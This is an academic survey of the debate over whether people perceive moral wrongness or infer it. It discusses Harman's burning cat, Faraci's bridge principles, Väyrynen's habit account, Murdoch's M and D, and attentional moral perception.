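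Some critics take the causal objection further. The shapes and colours of a pine tree seem enough to cause your experience, so its being a pine plays no causal role. If this argument rules out seeing wrongness, it also rules out seeing pines, and it resembles an old puzzle about how thoughts can cause actions when brain events already do. A defender of the perceptual account can reasonably treat it as a general problem rather than one specific to moral perception.

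### Why moral experiences would match moral facts

The puzzle about the observer's response is known as the reliability challenge. Crow (2014), in *The Mystery of Moral Perception*, takes it from Paul Benacerraf and Hartry Field, who asked how people could have reliable beliefs about mathematical objects that have no effects. When you grab a tomato, its roundness affects the signals that nerves in your hand send to your brain, and your brain turns those signals into an experience of something round. This explains why touch is a reliable guide to shape. If moral facts are non-natural and have no effects, the reliability of moral experience can't be explained in this way.

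Crow thinks this undermines one of the main attractions of moral perception, which is that it seems more scientific than rationalism, the view that pure thought can give us substantial knowledge. Many philosophers distrust rationalism because they can't see what would make such thought reliable. But a non-natural wrongness that people perceive is no less mysterious than one they know by thinking.

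Some beliefs may be reliable without any causal explanation. Crow's example is the belief that nothing can be red and green all over at the same time, which even a brain in a vat could know. He takes no position on whether lacking a causal explanation is a serious fault. But anyone who uses this example to defend moral perception is relying on knowledge gained by thought, so perception no longer has an advantage.

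Crow directs the challenge at non-naturalism, and Faraci's *Moral Perception and the Reliability Challenge* applies it to other kinds of realism as well. Faraci had argued earlier that moral perception depends on prior knowledge of bridge principles. In this later paper he grants, for the sake of argument, that a person's perceptual system might go from the burning of a cat to the wrongness of the act without her having any belief that connects them. He then imagines Sam, who believes that burning cats is wrong and applies this belief, and Diane, who has no such belief but whose perceptual system makes the same transition automatically. If Sam's belief is merely a product of his culture and for that reason can't give him knowledge, then Diane can't have knowledge either if her automatic response came from the same culture, because making the transition without conscious inference doesn't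 make her more reliable.

A defender of the perceptual account therefore needs to explain how someone like Diane comes to respond to the right things. Faraci compares two cases of learning. We learn to see chairs by trying out the concept and correcting our mistakes, and once we have mastered it, we may only need to apply it consistently to see a chair. Seeing that something is H2O is different, because mastering the concepts of hydrogen, oxygen and the number two doesn't tell you that the liquid in your glass is H2O. You also need to discover that connection, perhaps with an electron microscope.

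If moral concepts worked like the concept of a chair, anyone who fully understood "wrong" could recognise wrong acts. Faraci thinks only analytic naturalists can say this, since they hold that moral words mean the same as some natural description. But the explanation of how we recognise wrong acts would then depend on what "wrong" means, and would work equally well for someone who learned that meaning without perceiving anything.

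Other realists need something like the discovery about water. Diane might learn that burning cats is wrong by noticing that burnings go together with wrongness, but for that she must already be able to detect wrongness in some other way. If she detects it through pain, she must have learned that pain and wrongness go together, and we can ask again how she detected the wrongness. A microscope ends this regress in the case of water, but nobody has a comparable instrument for wrongness.

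Some defenders appeal to training or evolution. Sarah McGrath suggests that experience can train our perceptual systems to pick out morally relevant things, such as the whimper of a kicked dog, and that perception justifies moral beliefs when it reliably tracks the moral facts. Such training could make perception very sensitive to suffering, but its reliability about wrongness would depend on whether the training was morally sound. Werner suggests that people may have evolved to experience some things as attractive or repellent, which would help them act quickly. Faraci replies that philosophers often cite this aspect of our emotions as a reason to distrust moral reactions, and a reaction that helped our ancestors survive need not be correct.

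A more modest approach is to admit that moral experiences are often wrong and try to filter out the errors. Hutton, who thinks emotional experience can give us ethical knowledge, argues that a person with unreliable emotions can still form beliefs reliably if she responds to defeaters, which are reasons not to trust a particular experience. For example, she might ignore her anger at a colleague when she knows she has slept badly. Responding to defeaters would not help with a prejudice that everyone around her shares and nobody has reason to question.

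None of this shows that people lack moral knowledge. Faraci points out that the ancient Greeks knew things by looking, although they couldn't explain why their eyes were reliable. Some philosophers turned to perception because intuitionists could not explain why moral beliefs would be reliable. Faraci's complaint is that appealing to perception has not explained this so far either.

### Why observers of one scene disagree

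If people perceive wrongness, competent observers of the same act should usually agree about it, as they do about whether a cat is on a mat. Audi can easily explain agreement, because everyone can see the non-moral features through which we perceive a wrong. But as James Taggart objects in a 2014 review of Audi's book, this makes it harder to explain why people disagree so much.

Many disagreements are compatible with the perceptual account. One onlooker may miss a hard squeeze of the hand that another notices, or may know something about the two men that the other doesn't. If Werner is right that we can perceive the badness of pain but not whether an act is wrong all things considered, two people could also perceive the same badness and disagree about what outweighs it.

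Disagreement is a harder problem when both observers notice and know the same things. Audi argues that it threatens moral objectivity only if the two are epistemic peers, meaning they are equally rational and thoughtful and have considered the same relevant evidence equally carefully. He thinks people who disagree rarely, if ever, meet this standard, and that we are rarely justified in believing they do. He adds that when someone denies what you rationally believe, her denial is itself a reason to doubt that she is your peer on the matter, and that you are usually better placed to assess your own grounds than hers.

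Audi is right that real equality is hard to establish. But each side can use his reasoning against the other, so it gives neither side a reason the other should accept. Taggart finds Audi's reasoning dogmatic and thinks that some moral disagreements surely occur between peers. He would limit the authority of moral perception to basic truths that every minimally competent person already accepts. That would leave the burning cat as a case of moral perception but exclude most of the questions people argue about.

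Fuerstein (2013), in a review of Audi's *Moral Perception*, complains that Audi offers no compelling evidence that people's moral perceptions converge. Audi suggests that anyone who saw a person drop wet banana peels at the top of a public staircase would find it wrong. Even if that is true, observers might all be making the same quick inference. Agreement can also be a shared delusion, as when whole societies accepted racist beliefs. Ordinary perception can check our theories because some of what we see stays the same whatever we believe, and Fuerstein doubts that this is true of moral perception.

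Suppose two spectators at a bullfight both know the rules and see that the bull is in pain, but one finds the spectacle cruel and the other finds it noble. On the inferential account, they may simply hold different bridge principles. On the perceptual account, at least one of them is misperceiving, and a defender of this account should be able to say how to find out which. When two people disagree about a colour, we can ask them to sort samples that an instrument has already measured, and a colour-blind person will mix up samples that the other can tell apart. But the spectators may be equally good at telling one pass of the cape from another and at noticing signs of pain, and still disagree about whether the fight is cruel.

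## The case that moral knowledge is inferred

The inferential account easily explains the disagreement at the bullfight, but it describes less well how moral judgement feels. Burning the cat strikes Harman's passer-by as wrong without her thinking of a principle and applying it. If she is making an inference, she doesn't notice it.

### Inference by habit

Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, argues that habit can hide an inference. He says both sides can agree that the burning strikes the passer-by as wrong, that this affects what her overall experience is like, and that she needed moral training to respond this way. But when someone hears strange noises in a dark forest and feels afraid, the fear is part of her overall experience without being part of what she hears. Similarly, the wrongness could be part of the passer-by's experience without being part of what she sees.

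On Väyrynen's account, a person who sees youths setting a cat on fire perceives the youths, the fire and the cat's distress. These trigger moral beliefs she already has, such as that causing pointless suffering is normally wrong, and from long habit she immediately thinks that the act is wrong. The same beliefs have shaped her emotions over the years, so she feels revulsion as she thinks this, and the perception, thought and feeling seem like one experience. Väyrynen calls this an inference in a broad sense, since people can infer things without noticing it or being able to state their premises.

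He supports this account with the example of Harman's physicist, whom he calls Marie. A defender of moral perception might say that an experience represents badness if it reliably accompanies badness, would not easily occur without it, and leads straight to beliefs about it. But Marie's reaction to a vapour trail meets the same conditions for protons, and she may even have a distinctive feeling of conviction. It doesn't follow that the cloud chamber looks to her as if it contains a proton, because her training may only have made her judgement very quick.

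His other comparison is between two real people. Greg, an experienced winemaker, says he tastes various non-evaluative qualities in a wine and uses them to decide whether it is fine. Michael, a connoisseur, says he can taste the fineness too. Both men can recognise fine wine, and we have no reason to think Michael has any training or ability to discriminate that Greg lacks. Sometimes Greg reaches his verdict faster than usual and Michael reaches his more slowly. Väyrynen concludes that the two men probably do the same thing and differ only in how immediate the verdict is and how closely their enjoyment blends with the taste. If so, the passer-by's sincere report that she saw the wrongness is weak evidence that her visual experience contained it.

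Väyrynen adds that people respond morally to many things they don't perceive. A hit-and-run can strike you as wrong when you watch it, imagine it or read about it. A single ability that takes input from perception, imagination and belief would explain all these cases. If wrongness were part of visual experience, something else would still have to explain the imagined and reported cases. We would also have to suppose that visual experience goes beyond shapes and colours to include the cat's distress, and then beyond the distress to include the wrongness.

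### How much simplicity proves

Väyrynen concludes that his account is better because it explains at least as much with fewer assumptions, since everyone already accepts that people have habits of thought and that beliefs shape emotions. This is a reasonable way to choose between theories that fit the same observations, but the appeal to a single ability is weaker than it looks. You can learn that it is raining by looking out of the window, reading a weather report or noticing a row of wet umbrellas. It doesn't follow that you are merely inferring the rain when you look out of the window. Similarly, our ability to judge from a newspaper report that a hit-and-run was wrong doesn't show that we never perceive the wrongness of one we witness.

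His account is also simple partly because he leaves the details open. He says the mental step could be an implicit inference, or something more like recognising a pattern that one can't describe. A defender of the perceptual account might count the second as perception. So his argument is a stronger case against the claim that wrongness is part of visual experience than it is for inference.

A further test is whether moral experiences resist contrary beliefs, as visual illusions do. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even after you have measured them. If an act kept striking someone as wrong after she had firmly decided it was innocent, her experience would resemble the illusion. Väyrynen replies that habits and emotions can resist contrary beliefs just as strongly. A person may still feel disgust at affection between two men long after deciding there is nothing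 wrong with it.

He also points out that people who doubt how something looks will look more closely or measure it, while people who doubt a moral reaction usually search for relevant facts they may have missed, or imagine the situation from another point of view. The second approach is how someone would check a step in reasoning, and I think this is better evidence for Väyrynen's account than simplicity is.

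### A worked example

Some invented numbers show where the moral step comes in. Suppose you turn a corner, hear a dog yelp and see a man's boot moving beside it. He may be kicking the dog for fun, or he may have tripped over it. Before you heard or saw anything, you would have given a probability of 0.05 to his kicking a dog for fun. If he is doing so, the probability of a yelp and a moving boot is 0.8. If he isn't, it is 0.04. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that he is kicking the dog for fun is now:

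(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.04) = 0.04 / 0.078 ≈ 0.51

Then you see him grin. If a man kicking the dog for fun is ten times more likely to grin at such a moment than one who isn't, the odds that he is doing it for fun rise from about even to about 10.5 to 1, a probability of about 0.91.

So far, you have used the cues to reach a probability of 0.91 that the man is kicking the dog for fun. To reach a moral verdict, you also need a bridge principle that links what he is doing to whether it is wrong. Here that principle is a probability instead of a strict rule. Suppose you put the probability that the act is wrong at 0.99 if he is kicking the dog for fun and 0.05 if he isn't. The probability that he is acting wrongly is then 0.91 × 0.99 + 0.09 × 0.05, or about 0.91. Another observer agrees with you about everything except whether kicking dogs for fun is wrong. She gives that a probability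 of 0.5, so her result is about 0.46. A better view of the man would not resolve the disagreement, because even if you were both certain that he was kicking the dog for fun, you would be at 0.99 and she would still be at 0.5.

The calculation leaves open whether a trained observer makes an inference. It shows how confident someone with certain beliefs ought to be, but not how she becomes that confident. She might have learned to respond to the yelp, the boot and the grin with the right degree of confidence, even if nothing in her mind corresponds to the figure 0.99. The calculation also assumes that the cues bear on wrongness only by showing what the man is doing, which someone who thinks we see wrongness directly could deny.

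Even if her brain performed such a calculation, this would not tell us what justifies her belief. In *Moral perception, inference, and intuition*, Wodak (2019) separates how a belief is formed from what justifies it. Some theorists, including Jerry Fodor, think that perception itself involves unconscious inference. One can agree with them and still deny that the premises justify a perceptual belief. You may know that an adult deliberately struck a child but not know the complicated premises your visual system used, or know them less well. The inferential account therefore needs a separate argument that the observer's justification depends on a bridge principle.

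### Seeing anger in a scowl

Faraci (2015), in *A Hard Look at Moral Perception*, supports this case with an example about anger. Norm and Vera are driving when a bus cuts them off. Vera scowls, and Norm sees that she is angry. Some philosophers think he perceives her anger, while others think he perceives the scowl and infers the anger. Faraci argues that this makes little difference to how Norm knows. He relies on her behaviour either way, so he must know that scowls like hers indicate anger.

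Faraci generalises this into a principle he calls Mediation. If you perceive one thing by way of an experience of another, your perception gives you knowledge only if you have background knowledge of how the two are related. On this principle, people who perceive wrongness by way of non-moral experiences can know that an act is wrong only if they know bridge principles connecting the non-moral to the moral.

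Faraci uses convincing fakes to show that people do perceive wrongness in this way. Suppose Norm claims to be telepathic, and Vera, a good actor, tests him by pretending to be angry. If Norm still perceives anger, he was relying on her behaviour. Similarly, a mechanical cat in holographic flames would still look like the victim of a wrong. Sturgeon's test, in Faraci's version, removes the wrongness by having the youths pet the cat instead of torturing it, but this also changes what the observer sees. The mechanical cat avoids that problem because it removes the wrongness without changing the appearance.

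Faraci considers three ways of escaping his conclusion:

- **Reject Mediation.** He replies that if Norm had no reason to connect scowls with anger, seeing a scowl could not tell him that Vera was angry.
- **Deny that the fakes would fool people.** He accepts that this is an empirical question but has no doubt that they would.
- **Explain the effect of the fakes differently.** A motorcyclist wearing a convincing bus façade could fool Vera, yet she seems to see real buses without relying on a belief that links certain shapes to buses. Perhaps her experience of those shapes simply is an experience of a bus. If an experience of suffering could likewise be an experience of wrongness, nobody would need a principle to link them. Faraci replies that people can have one without the other, as when someone who lacks empathy sees the cat's suffering but the act does not strike him as wrong.

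Faraci admits that his reply to the third escape may not be decisive, so his conclusion holds only if moral and non-moral experiences differ in this way. The first escape also remains partly open. Some philosophers think perception justifies beliefs on its own, so Norm needs no knowledge about scowls. Faraci answers that whatever makes Norm's perception reliable must in some sense be available to Norm. Otherwise Norm would be like a clairvoyant whose visions are always right but who has no idea why. Philosophers who think reliability is enough for knowledge will say the clairvoyant does know.

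If Faraci is right, people need some way of knowing the bridge principles. They might know them independently of experience, perceive them, or infer them from other things they know. The first option already abandons a purely perceptual account. The other two depend on earlier perceptions of wrongness, which themselves required bridge principles. Faraci concludes that people must know the most fundamental principles in some way other than perception. Moral perception could still exist, but it could not be the source of all moral knowledge.

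### Knowledge below the level of belief

Werner (2018), in *Moral Perception without (Prior) Moral Knowledge*, objects that this requires too much of the perceiver. He can easily tell a piano from an acoustic guitar by ear, but he can't say which features of tone and timbre distinguish them, and he has no beliefs about how he does it. His auditory system contains information that takes him reliably from the low-level sounds to the experience of a piano. Werner calls such information subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief, and thinks it can take the place of the background knowledge that Faraci requires.

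We also need to acquire this information somehow. Werner's model is the way we learn to see chairs, by having our mistakes corrected.

In the later paper, where he grants Werner this point, Faraci also withdraws his earlier question of whether moral knowledge is "purely" perceptual. If we had evolved to move automatically from seeing scowls to seeing anger, we would not have learned the connection through perception, but our knowledge that someone is angry might still count as perceptual.

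Werner's reply therefore preserves the possibility of moral perception without prior moral beliefs, but he still has to explain why the information in the perceptual system is accurate. His own example makes this harder. If you mistake a cardboard prop for a chair, you find out when you sit on it. When a child misjudges an act, other people usually correct her, so her perceptual system learns to match their moral opinions. A victim's cries can correct her too, but she learns from them to detect pain, and she still has to get from detecting pain to recognizing that an act is wrong.

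Information below the level of belief is also hard to examine. When someone relies on a principle, others can ask her to state it and can suggest counterexamples. But if her perceptual system produces the verdict, she may be able to defend it only by saying that the act looks wrong. This matters most when another observer disagrees.

### When beliefs change what people see

Many defenders of moral perception think that people come to experience acts as wrong through cognitive penetration, the influence of other mental states on perceptual experience. For example, the passer-by's belief that cruelty to animals is wrong might shape her emotional response to the burning cat, and this response might make the act look wrong to her. The proposal explains why people with different moral beliefs have different moral experiences, but it has two drawbacks.

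One problem, already raised about Norma, is that the experience may be no better as evidence than the belief behind it. If you remember a date you got from an unreliable source, remembering it does not make it more trustworthy. Following Cowan, Väyrynen argues that the same is true of moral experiences that depend on moral beliefs. The verdict that comes from the experience can be justified only if the belief is, and even then perception has not provided an independent source of moral knowledge.

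The other drawback is that a biased belief may produce an experience that then seems to support it. Susanna Siegel has examined this danger for perception in general. In the example of the dog, suppose the man is grimacing with effort, but you already distrust him and see the grimace as a grin. You treat the grin as new evidence and your confidence rises from 0.51 to 0.91, although your own suspicion caused the change. An observer who could not see his face would have stayed at 0.51 and been better off. If the suspicion concerned a whole group, each such experience would strengthen the prejudice that produced it.

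One reply is that experience gives immediate justification, whatever caused the experience. A belief can help to cause an experience without being one of your reasons, just as putting on your glasses helps you see a bird without being evidence that the bird is there. On this view the passer-by would be justified, but so would the suspicious observer who trusts a grin that she supplied herself. A defender might add that she loses this justification when she learns about her bias, but this implies that she is better justified if she remains unaware of it.

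Another reply appeals to slow perceptual learning. Long practice may change a person's perceptual system so that she notices more, whatever she currently believes. If moral experience developed this way, it would not depend on her current moral beliefs, and Väyrynen allows that it might then provide independent justification. He doubts that it develops this way, because moral experiences seem to change along with moral beliefs. For example, people who come to think that eating meat is wrong often begin to see it differently. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and whether beliefs alter perception at all is partly an experimental question.

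Slow learning weakens the vicious circle. If your present suspicions don't change what you see, then what you see can count against what you believe. But prejudice can also enter during the learning itself, when a child learns from the people around her which acts and which people to treat with suspicion.

### Perceptual knowledge without moral content

These problems arise because the defender tries to make wrongness part of experience, which Sarah McGrath's version of the perceptual account does not need to do. J. L. Mackie had argued that moral knowledge would require a faculty unlike our ordinary ways of knowing, and that we have no such faculty. In *Moral knowledge by perception* (2004), McGrath replies that if we have moral knowledge, we sometimes get it by perception.

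In one of her examples, Alice believes that homosexuality is wrong because she accepts the authority of scripture. Then she gets to know Bob and Chuck, a couple next door, and gradually comes to believe that there is nothing wrong with their relationship. Her principles imply that it is wrong, and she discovers nothing about the couple that would make it permissible under those principles.

Faraci points out that Alice would have changed her mind in the same way if Bob and Chuck had been heterosexual actors preparing for a performance. This suggests that her new belief rests on the non-moral things she observed, but it doesn't identify the principle she used. Väyrynen could say that she also had some less explicit beliefs, perhaps about the value of affection, and that these finally outweighed what she had learned from scripture. That is possible, but without independent evidence of such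 beliefs, Väyrynen would only be assuming that she must have made an inference.

In later work, which Wodak discusses, McGrath considers someone walking through a grocery store parking lot who sees a frustrated adult strike a child across the face. According to McGrath, the observer can know by perception that the adult acted wrongly even if her visual experience does not represent wrongness. What she sees prompts an immediate belief that she does not infer from anything else. McGrath therefore has to reject the matching content constraint, but Väyrynen's arguments against moral content in experience do not refute her.

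McGrath's main target is a simple inferential model, in which the observer reasons that the adult did a certain thing, that anyone who does that thing acts wrongly, and that the adult therefore acted wrongly. The difficulty is specifying what the adult did. No arrangement of colours and shapes is enough to make an act wrong. A richer description, such as an adult hurting a child out of frustration, assumes that people can perceive pain and frustration, and McGrath asks what principled reason then remains for excluding wrongness. She also argues that the observer must base her belief on a good argument, not just have one available, and the observer seems unlikely to have done so if she has never thought of the argument.

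Wodak replies that people know many things by applying rules they can't state. English speakers can tell at once that "this sentence are ungrammatical" contains a mistake, but most would struggle to state the rules of agreement accurately. If they can base their knowledge on complex grammatical rules, they may be able to do the same with moral rules. The comparison is helpful but inconclusive, since many linguists and philosophers would say we know such things by linguistic intuition, not inference.

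Wodak's other reply is that the rules can have exceptions. Following the philosopher John Horty, he compares them to the default that birds fly. If all you know about Tweety is that she is a bird, you can reasonably conclude that she flies, although penguins don't. "Hitting children is wrong" might work the same way. McGrath argues that if the rule means that most cases of hitting children are wrong, people can learn it only from cases they have already judged to be wrong, so the perceptual account is still the better one. Wodak answers that the rule describes what is characteristic of such acts, not how often they are wrong. But the inferential account still has to explain how anyone knows what is characteristic without first judging some cases.

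### Whether verdicts or principles come first

Williamson (2022), in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, argues that this cannot be done. He focuses on the moral knowledge ordinary people have before they do any moral theory, such as that slavery is wrong. He assumes for the purposes of the paper that there are moral truths, and asks whether they are harder to know than other truths.

On the inferential account, someone who judges that it was wrong to poison a man called Alex relies on a description of the poisoning and a principle that everything fitting the description is wrong. Williamson objects that we are usually more confident of the judgment than of any such principle. A simple principle is likely to have exceptions (he thinks it would not have been wrong to poison Hitler in 1939), but these don't make us doubt that poisoning Alex was wrong. So at least some of our confidence must come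 from something other than the principle.

He also asks how we could verify the principle. The most basic way is to suppose that an unspecified act fits the description and then judge whether that act is wrong. But this requires the ability to judge cases, which the principle was supposed to explain. If every verdict required a principle and every principle required an earlier verdict, we could never reach a first verdict. Replacing strict principles with rules that allow exceptions does not help, because we would have to verify those rules too.

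Williamson thinks that we can recognise wrong acts, just as we can recognise plants, furniture, rudeness and kindness. An expert chess player can see that a position is a win for black, a psychologically competent person can see that a kick was deliberate, and a morally competent person can sometimes see that the kick was wrong. People can use this capacity to formulate principles, and then use those principles to correct it. So some moral judgements may be inferences, but not all can be.

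Faraci argues that perceiving wrongness requires principles that we did not get from perception. Williamson reverses this regress, arguing that we could not get the principles without a capacity to judge cases. The two arguments are compatible because this capacity also works on imagined cases. You do not need your eyes or ears to recognise that an imagined poisoning would be wrong. Williamson's argument is therefore strong evidence against the view that all moral judgement is inference, but weaker evidence that the basic judgements are perceptual.

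Williamson also answers the worry that our moral beliefs merely reflect our upbringing. If you had grown up in a society that accepted slavery, you might have thought slavery was permissible. But if you had grown up among people who were sure the earth was flat, you would have believed them too, and this doesn't stop you from knowing that it is round. On his view, only errors that could easily have occurred threaten knowledge. This is a good reply for beliefs as secure as the belief that slavery is wrong, but it is less convincing for the opinions of the spectators at the bullfight, since either spectator could easily have come to share the other's opinion.

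### What imagination can already do

If people can recognise wrongs in imagination, it may not matter much whether they can also see them. Milona develops this argument in *On the Epistemological Significance of Value Perception*. He leaves open the possibility that value is part of ordinary sensory experience, but argues that anyone who believes this should also accept that it makes little difference to how we know about value.

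Milona imagines a toddler who has never perceived anything as wrong. She laughs as she remembers pushing another child into the mud. Then her attention turns to the other child's pain and embarrassment, and what she did strikes her as wrong. She is not looking at anything relevant, yet her experience seems to support her belief as well as if she had noticed the wrongness at the time. He concludes that the sense of wrongness provides the justification, and can do so with or without vision.

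Perception seems to have an advantage over imagination because it is more vivid. A woman might imagine killing her rival and think it would be good, then realise how bad it is only when she sees him gasping for breath. Milona accepts that perception may reveal more in such cases. But he attributes this to how vividly it presents the man's suffering, which it would do even if the badness were not part of her visual experience.

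A defender might answer that people can imagine wrongness only because they have perceived it, just as they may need to see colours before they can imagine them. Milona replies that this needs evidence. Mathematics also requires some experience, but nobody thinks we must perceive mathematical truths before we can have justified mathematical beliefs.

Milona's argument addresses people who already think that moral experiences justify beliefs immediately. Väyrynen could reply that the toddler's reaction to a memory depends on moral beliefs just as much as a reaction to something she sees. So Milona doesn't settle whether moral knowledge is inferred, but he does show that a defender of non-inferential moral knowledge can give up the claim that wrongness is part of what we see. He thinks it may matter much more whether desires and emotions are themselves experiences of value, since people have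 them in response to both real and imagined events.

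## Attention, emotion and intuition as other routes

If people can recognise wrongs in memory and imagination as well as in person, moral skill may depend less on what people see than on how well they respond to situations. Aristotle describes it this way in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he writes that a good-tempered person gets angry with the right people, about the right things and for the right length of time. He thinks no formula can state how far someone may stray from this before she deserves blame, because the answer depends on the particular facts and people must judge it by perception. They develop the sensitivity this requires through upbringing and practice, much as they learn a craft.

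John McDowell gave this idea its best-known modern form in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). On his view, a kind person is reliably sensitive to what kindness requires of her in each situation, and he calls this sensitivity "a sort of perceptual capacity". He also claims that nobody can codify what virtue requires as rules that someone without this sensitivity could apply. However carefully we wrote rules for kindness, we would sooner or later meet a case where following them to the letter struck us as wrong. For example, telling a friend that she sings badly may be kind before an expensive audition and unkind at her birthday party. We could add an exception for parties, but we would need the sensitivity to know that the rule needed one.

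McDowell thinks this seems mysterious only because of our prejudice that someone who judges consistently must be following a rule she could state. But even a person who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 relies at each step on finding the next number obvious, as other people with the same training do. This is a strong argument against short lists of moral rules, but a weaker one against rules that people follow without being able to state, like the grammatical rules Wodak describes, because our failure to write a rule down doesn't show that there isn't one.

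Vance and Werner (2022) explain in *Attentional Moral Perception* that McDowell also compares values to colours. On his view, both are real, although both depend on human responses. People agree far more about colours than about values, and McDowell thinks this is because detecting values takes expertise. The virtuous person resembles a birdwatcher who can identify a species from a glimpse. But others can check a birdwatcher's identification by photographing or catching the bird, whereas people who disagree about what is kind often also disagree about who is a good judge of kindness.

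### Murdoch's mother-in-law

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch thought that much of moral life takes place before anyone decides what to do. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970) she imagines a woman, M, who thinks that her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, vulgar, noisy and tiresomely juvenile, but she behaves beautifully towards her and never shows what she thinks. Murdoch suggests that D may since have emigrated or died, so any change must take place in M's mind. M then admits to herself that she is old-fashioned, possibly snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. She gradually comes to see D as refreshingly simple, cheerful and delightfully youthful.

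Murdoch calls this kind of attention "a just and loving gaze". Ratajczyk (2023), in *Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension*, traces the idea to the French philosopher Simone Weil, who thought we must empty our minds of ourselves to attend properly to another person. As the philosopher Christopher Cordner points out, M redescribes details she had already noticed about D. She doesn't need more information. Her jealousy had determined how those details looked to her.

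Murdoch's example differs from Harman's in that M isn't judging an act and never perceives that anything is wrong. Some readers therefore deny that Murdoch has a theory of moral perception and take her to be saying only that paying attention is a moral achievement. Silvia Panizza disagrees, arguing that for Murdoch we see the world through concepts such as dignity and spontaneity from the start, and that our grasp of these concepts deepens as we use them. If so, both the perceptual and the inferential accounts are wrong to assume that people first see a non-moral scene and then detect or infer something moral about it.

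Panizza also thinks the example counts against explaining moral perception by supervenience, since M comes to see D differently although nothing physical about D has changed. This doesn't follow, because supervenience is a claim about D's own properties, which can stay the same while M corrects a mistake about them.

It is harder to tell whether M has corrected a mistake. Murdoch describes her as intelligent and well-intentioned, so we naturally assume that her second opinion is the true one. M had good reason to distrust the first, because snobbery and jealousy would have produced it whatever D was like. But a wish for peace in the family could have produced the second in the same way. Removing one bias makes M more likely to be right but doesn't guarantee it.

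Ratajczyk adds that M needs imagination to see D as she is. Murdoch distinguishes imagination, which explores what is really there, from fantasy, which creates false pictures to comfort the self. Ratajczyk takes one example from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's discussion of Henry James's novel *The Golden Bowl*. Adam Verver has to accept that his married daughter no longer depends on him. He does so by picturing her as a shining creature afloat in a warm summer sea. Nussbaum thinks the bare thought "she is an autonomous adult" would leave out much of what he has understood.

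Imagination in this sense need not come after seeing. Ratajczyk mentions an Indian farmer who looks at mango trees during a ruinous heatwave and sees his family's legacy, because his grandfather planted them. A lack of imagination can also look like a kind of blindness. The German writer Uwe Timm was horrified by the diary that his brother kept as a soldier in the SS, in which he recorded vehicles and casualties and almost nothing about the people around him. (Ratajczyk allows that the brother may have written this way to protect himself.)

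Ratajczyk believes that this approach avoids the objection that wrongness has no typical look. On the imaginative view, we perceive a particular person or situation and gradually come to understand it. But this changes the question. Even if M comes to know D much better, we can still ask how anyone gets from knowing a person or situation well to knowing that someone has acted wrongly.

Imagination can also make moral vision worse. Ratajczyk discusses a British newspaper columnist who compared migrants crossing the Mediterranean to cockroaches. The comparison is vivid, but anyone who sees drowned people through it will miss what matters most about them, so vividness is no sign of accuracy. Murdoch's advice to look for the influence of the ego helps when a false picture flatters the person who holds it, but people can also pick up false pictures from those around them without gaining anything.

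### Attention without moral content

Vance and Werner turn the idea of moral sensitivity into a claim that psychologists can test. They call it attentional moral perception, and it has two parts:

1. Perceptual attention tends to pick out the features of a situation that make a moral difference, and this affects what people experience.
2. Changing what people attend to can change their moral judgements and decisions.

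These features are mostly non-moral. A person's wince can matter morally, as can the colour of a traffic light when a car has hit a pedestrian. If moral perception is contentful, Harman's passer-by experiences the burning of the cat *as* wrong. On the attentional view, it is enough that the flames and the animal's struggles hold her attention and influence her judgement. Wrongness doesn't have to appear in her experience, so objections about what it looks like and what it can cause don't arise.

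Vance and Werner illustrate the view with an example from the philosopher Lawrence Blum. John and Joan are sitting on a subway train near a woman who is standing with two full shopping bags. John is aware of her but pays her little attention, while Joan notices that she is uncomfortable. Both can see her equally well, and a rule about giving up one's seat would not help John, because he hasn't noticed that the situation calls for it.

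According to Vance and Werner, attention explains three abilities that philosophers since McDowell have credited to virtuous people: noticing morally relevant features that others miss, recognising that a situation calls for moral thought before applying any theory to it, and making fewer mistakes about such things as whether someone is suffering. Vance and Werner support the third claim only indirectly, partly because any measure of moral accuracy risks assuming a disputed moral theory. Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, gives them a better argument. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people report a thing's features more accurately when they attend to it, so someone who attends to the woman with the bags is more likely to be right about how she feels.

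People can also avoid moral knowledge by directing their attention elsewhere. Vance and Werner cite research suggesting that people who cheat look less at the information that would show them they are cheating. Virtue therefore requires attending to the right things even when they are unwelcome.

### Whether the sensitivity is perceptual

Toribio (2024), in *Seeing Wrongness*, accepts that attention matters but argues that the evidence for the attentional view mainly concerns thought and memory. For instance, Vance and Werner rely on a finding that people identify briefly flashed moral words more often than other words. But identifying a word means matching what you see to something in memory. People who have just read "doctor" recognise "nurse" more quickly because the first word makes related words easier to retrieve. Moral words are also related to one another, so reading some may make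 others easier to identify without any special visual sensitivity to morality.

Similarly, she says the traffic light's redness matters morally only to someone who has learned what a red light means. If this background knowledge explains why the redness stands out, the attentional view may be open to a version of Reiland's objection to contentful moral perception, that perception adds nothing to the explanation.

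This objection challenges the theory's name more than its usefulness. Vance and Werner already allow that moral concepts and past judgements may shape attention over time. Even if Joan notices the woman's discomfort because of what she has learned, she still notices it and John does not. But if Toribio is right, we cannot cite Joan's sensitivity as evidence that perception detects moral features independently of the observer's existing beliefs.

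Toribio also asks what directs attention. She draws on the philosopher Jessie Munton's account of prejudice as a way of organising information. For example, a prejudiced person who learns that someone is a Muslim immediately thinks of terrorism and does not easily recall other facts about them. Each piece of information might be true, and the fault would lie in which ones come to mind most easily. People who sincerely believe in equality can be prejudiced in this way, which explains why they may not notice that they are treating someone unfairly. Toribio suggests that a virtuous person organises information around moral categories such as right and wrong, but she leaves it to other theories to explain how people acquire those categories.

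### What attention leaves out

Hutton thinks this omission is serious. He agrees that attention explains all three abilities Vance and Werner describe, but argues that it cannot explain how anyone knows that an act is wrong. The senses cannot detect some of the relevant facts. To judge a politician's coded racist remark, for example, you have to know how people have used such phrases before. More importantly, attention to non-moral features reveals only non-moral facts. However closely the passer-by watches the cat's agony, she still needs some way to get from seeing the agony to knowing that the act is wrong. Toribio's paper opens with a remark by the philosopher Quill Kukla that illustrates the difficulty: "Careful attention will not reveal colors to the color-blind."

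Vance and Werner could accept this, because they claim only that attention helps people detect moral properties indirectly, not that it gives moral knowledge by itself. But then an opponent of moral perception can accept everything they say. On the inferential account, attention gives Joan better premises, and she uses a bridge principle to infer from the woman's discomfort that she herself should stand up.

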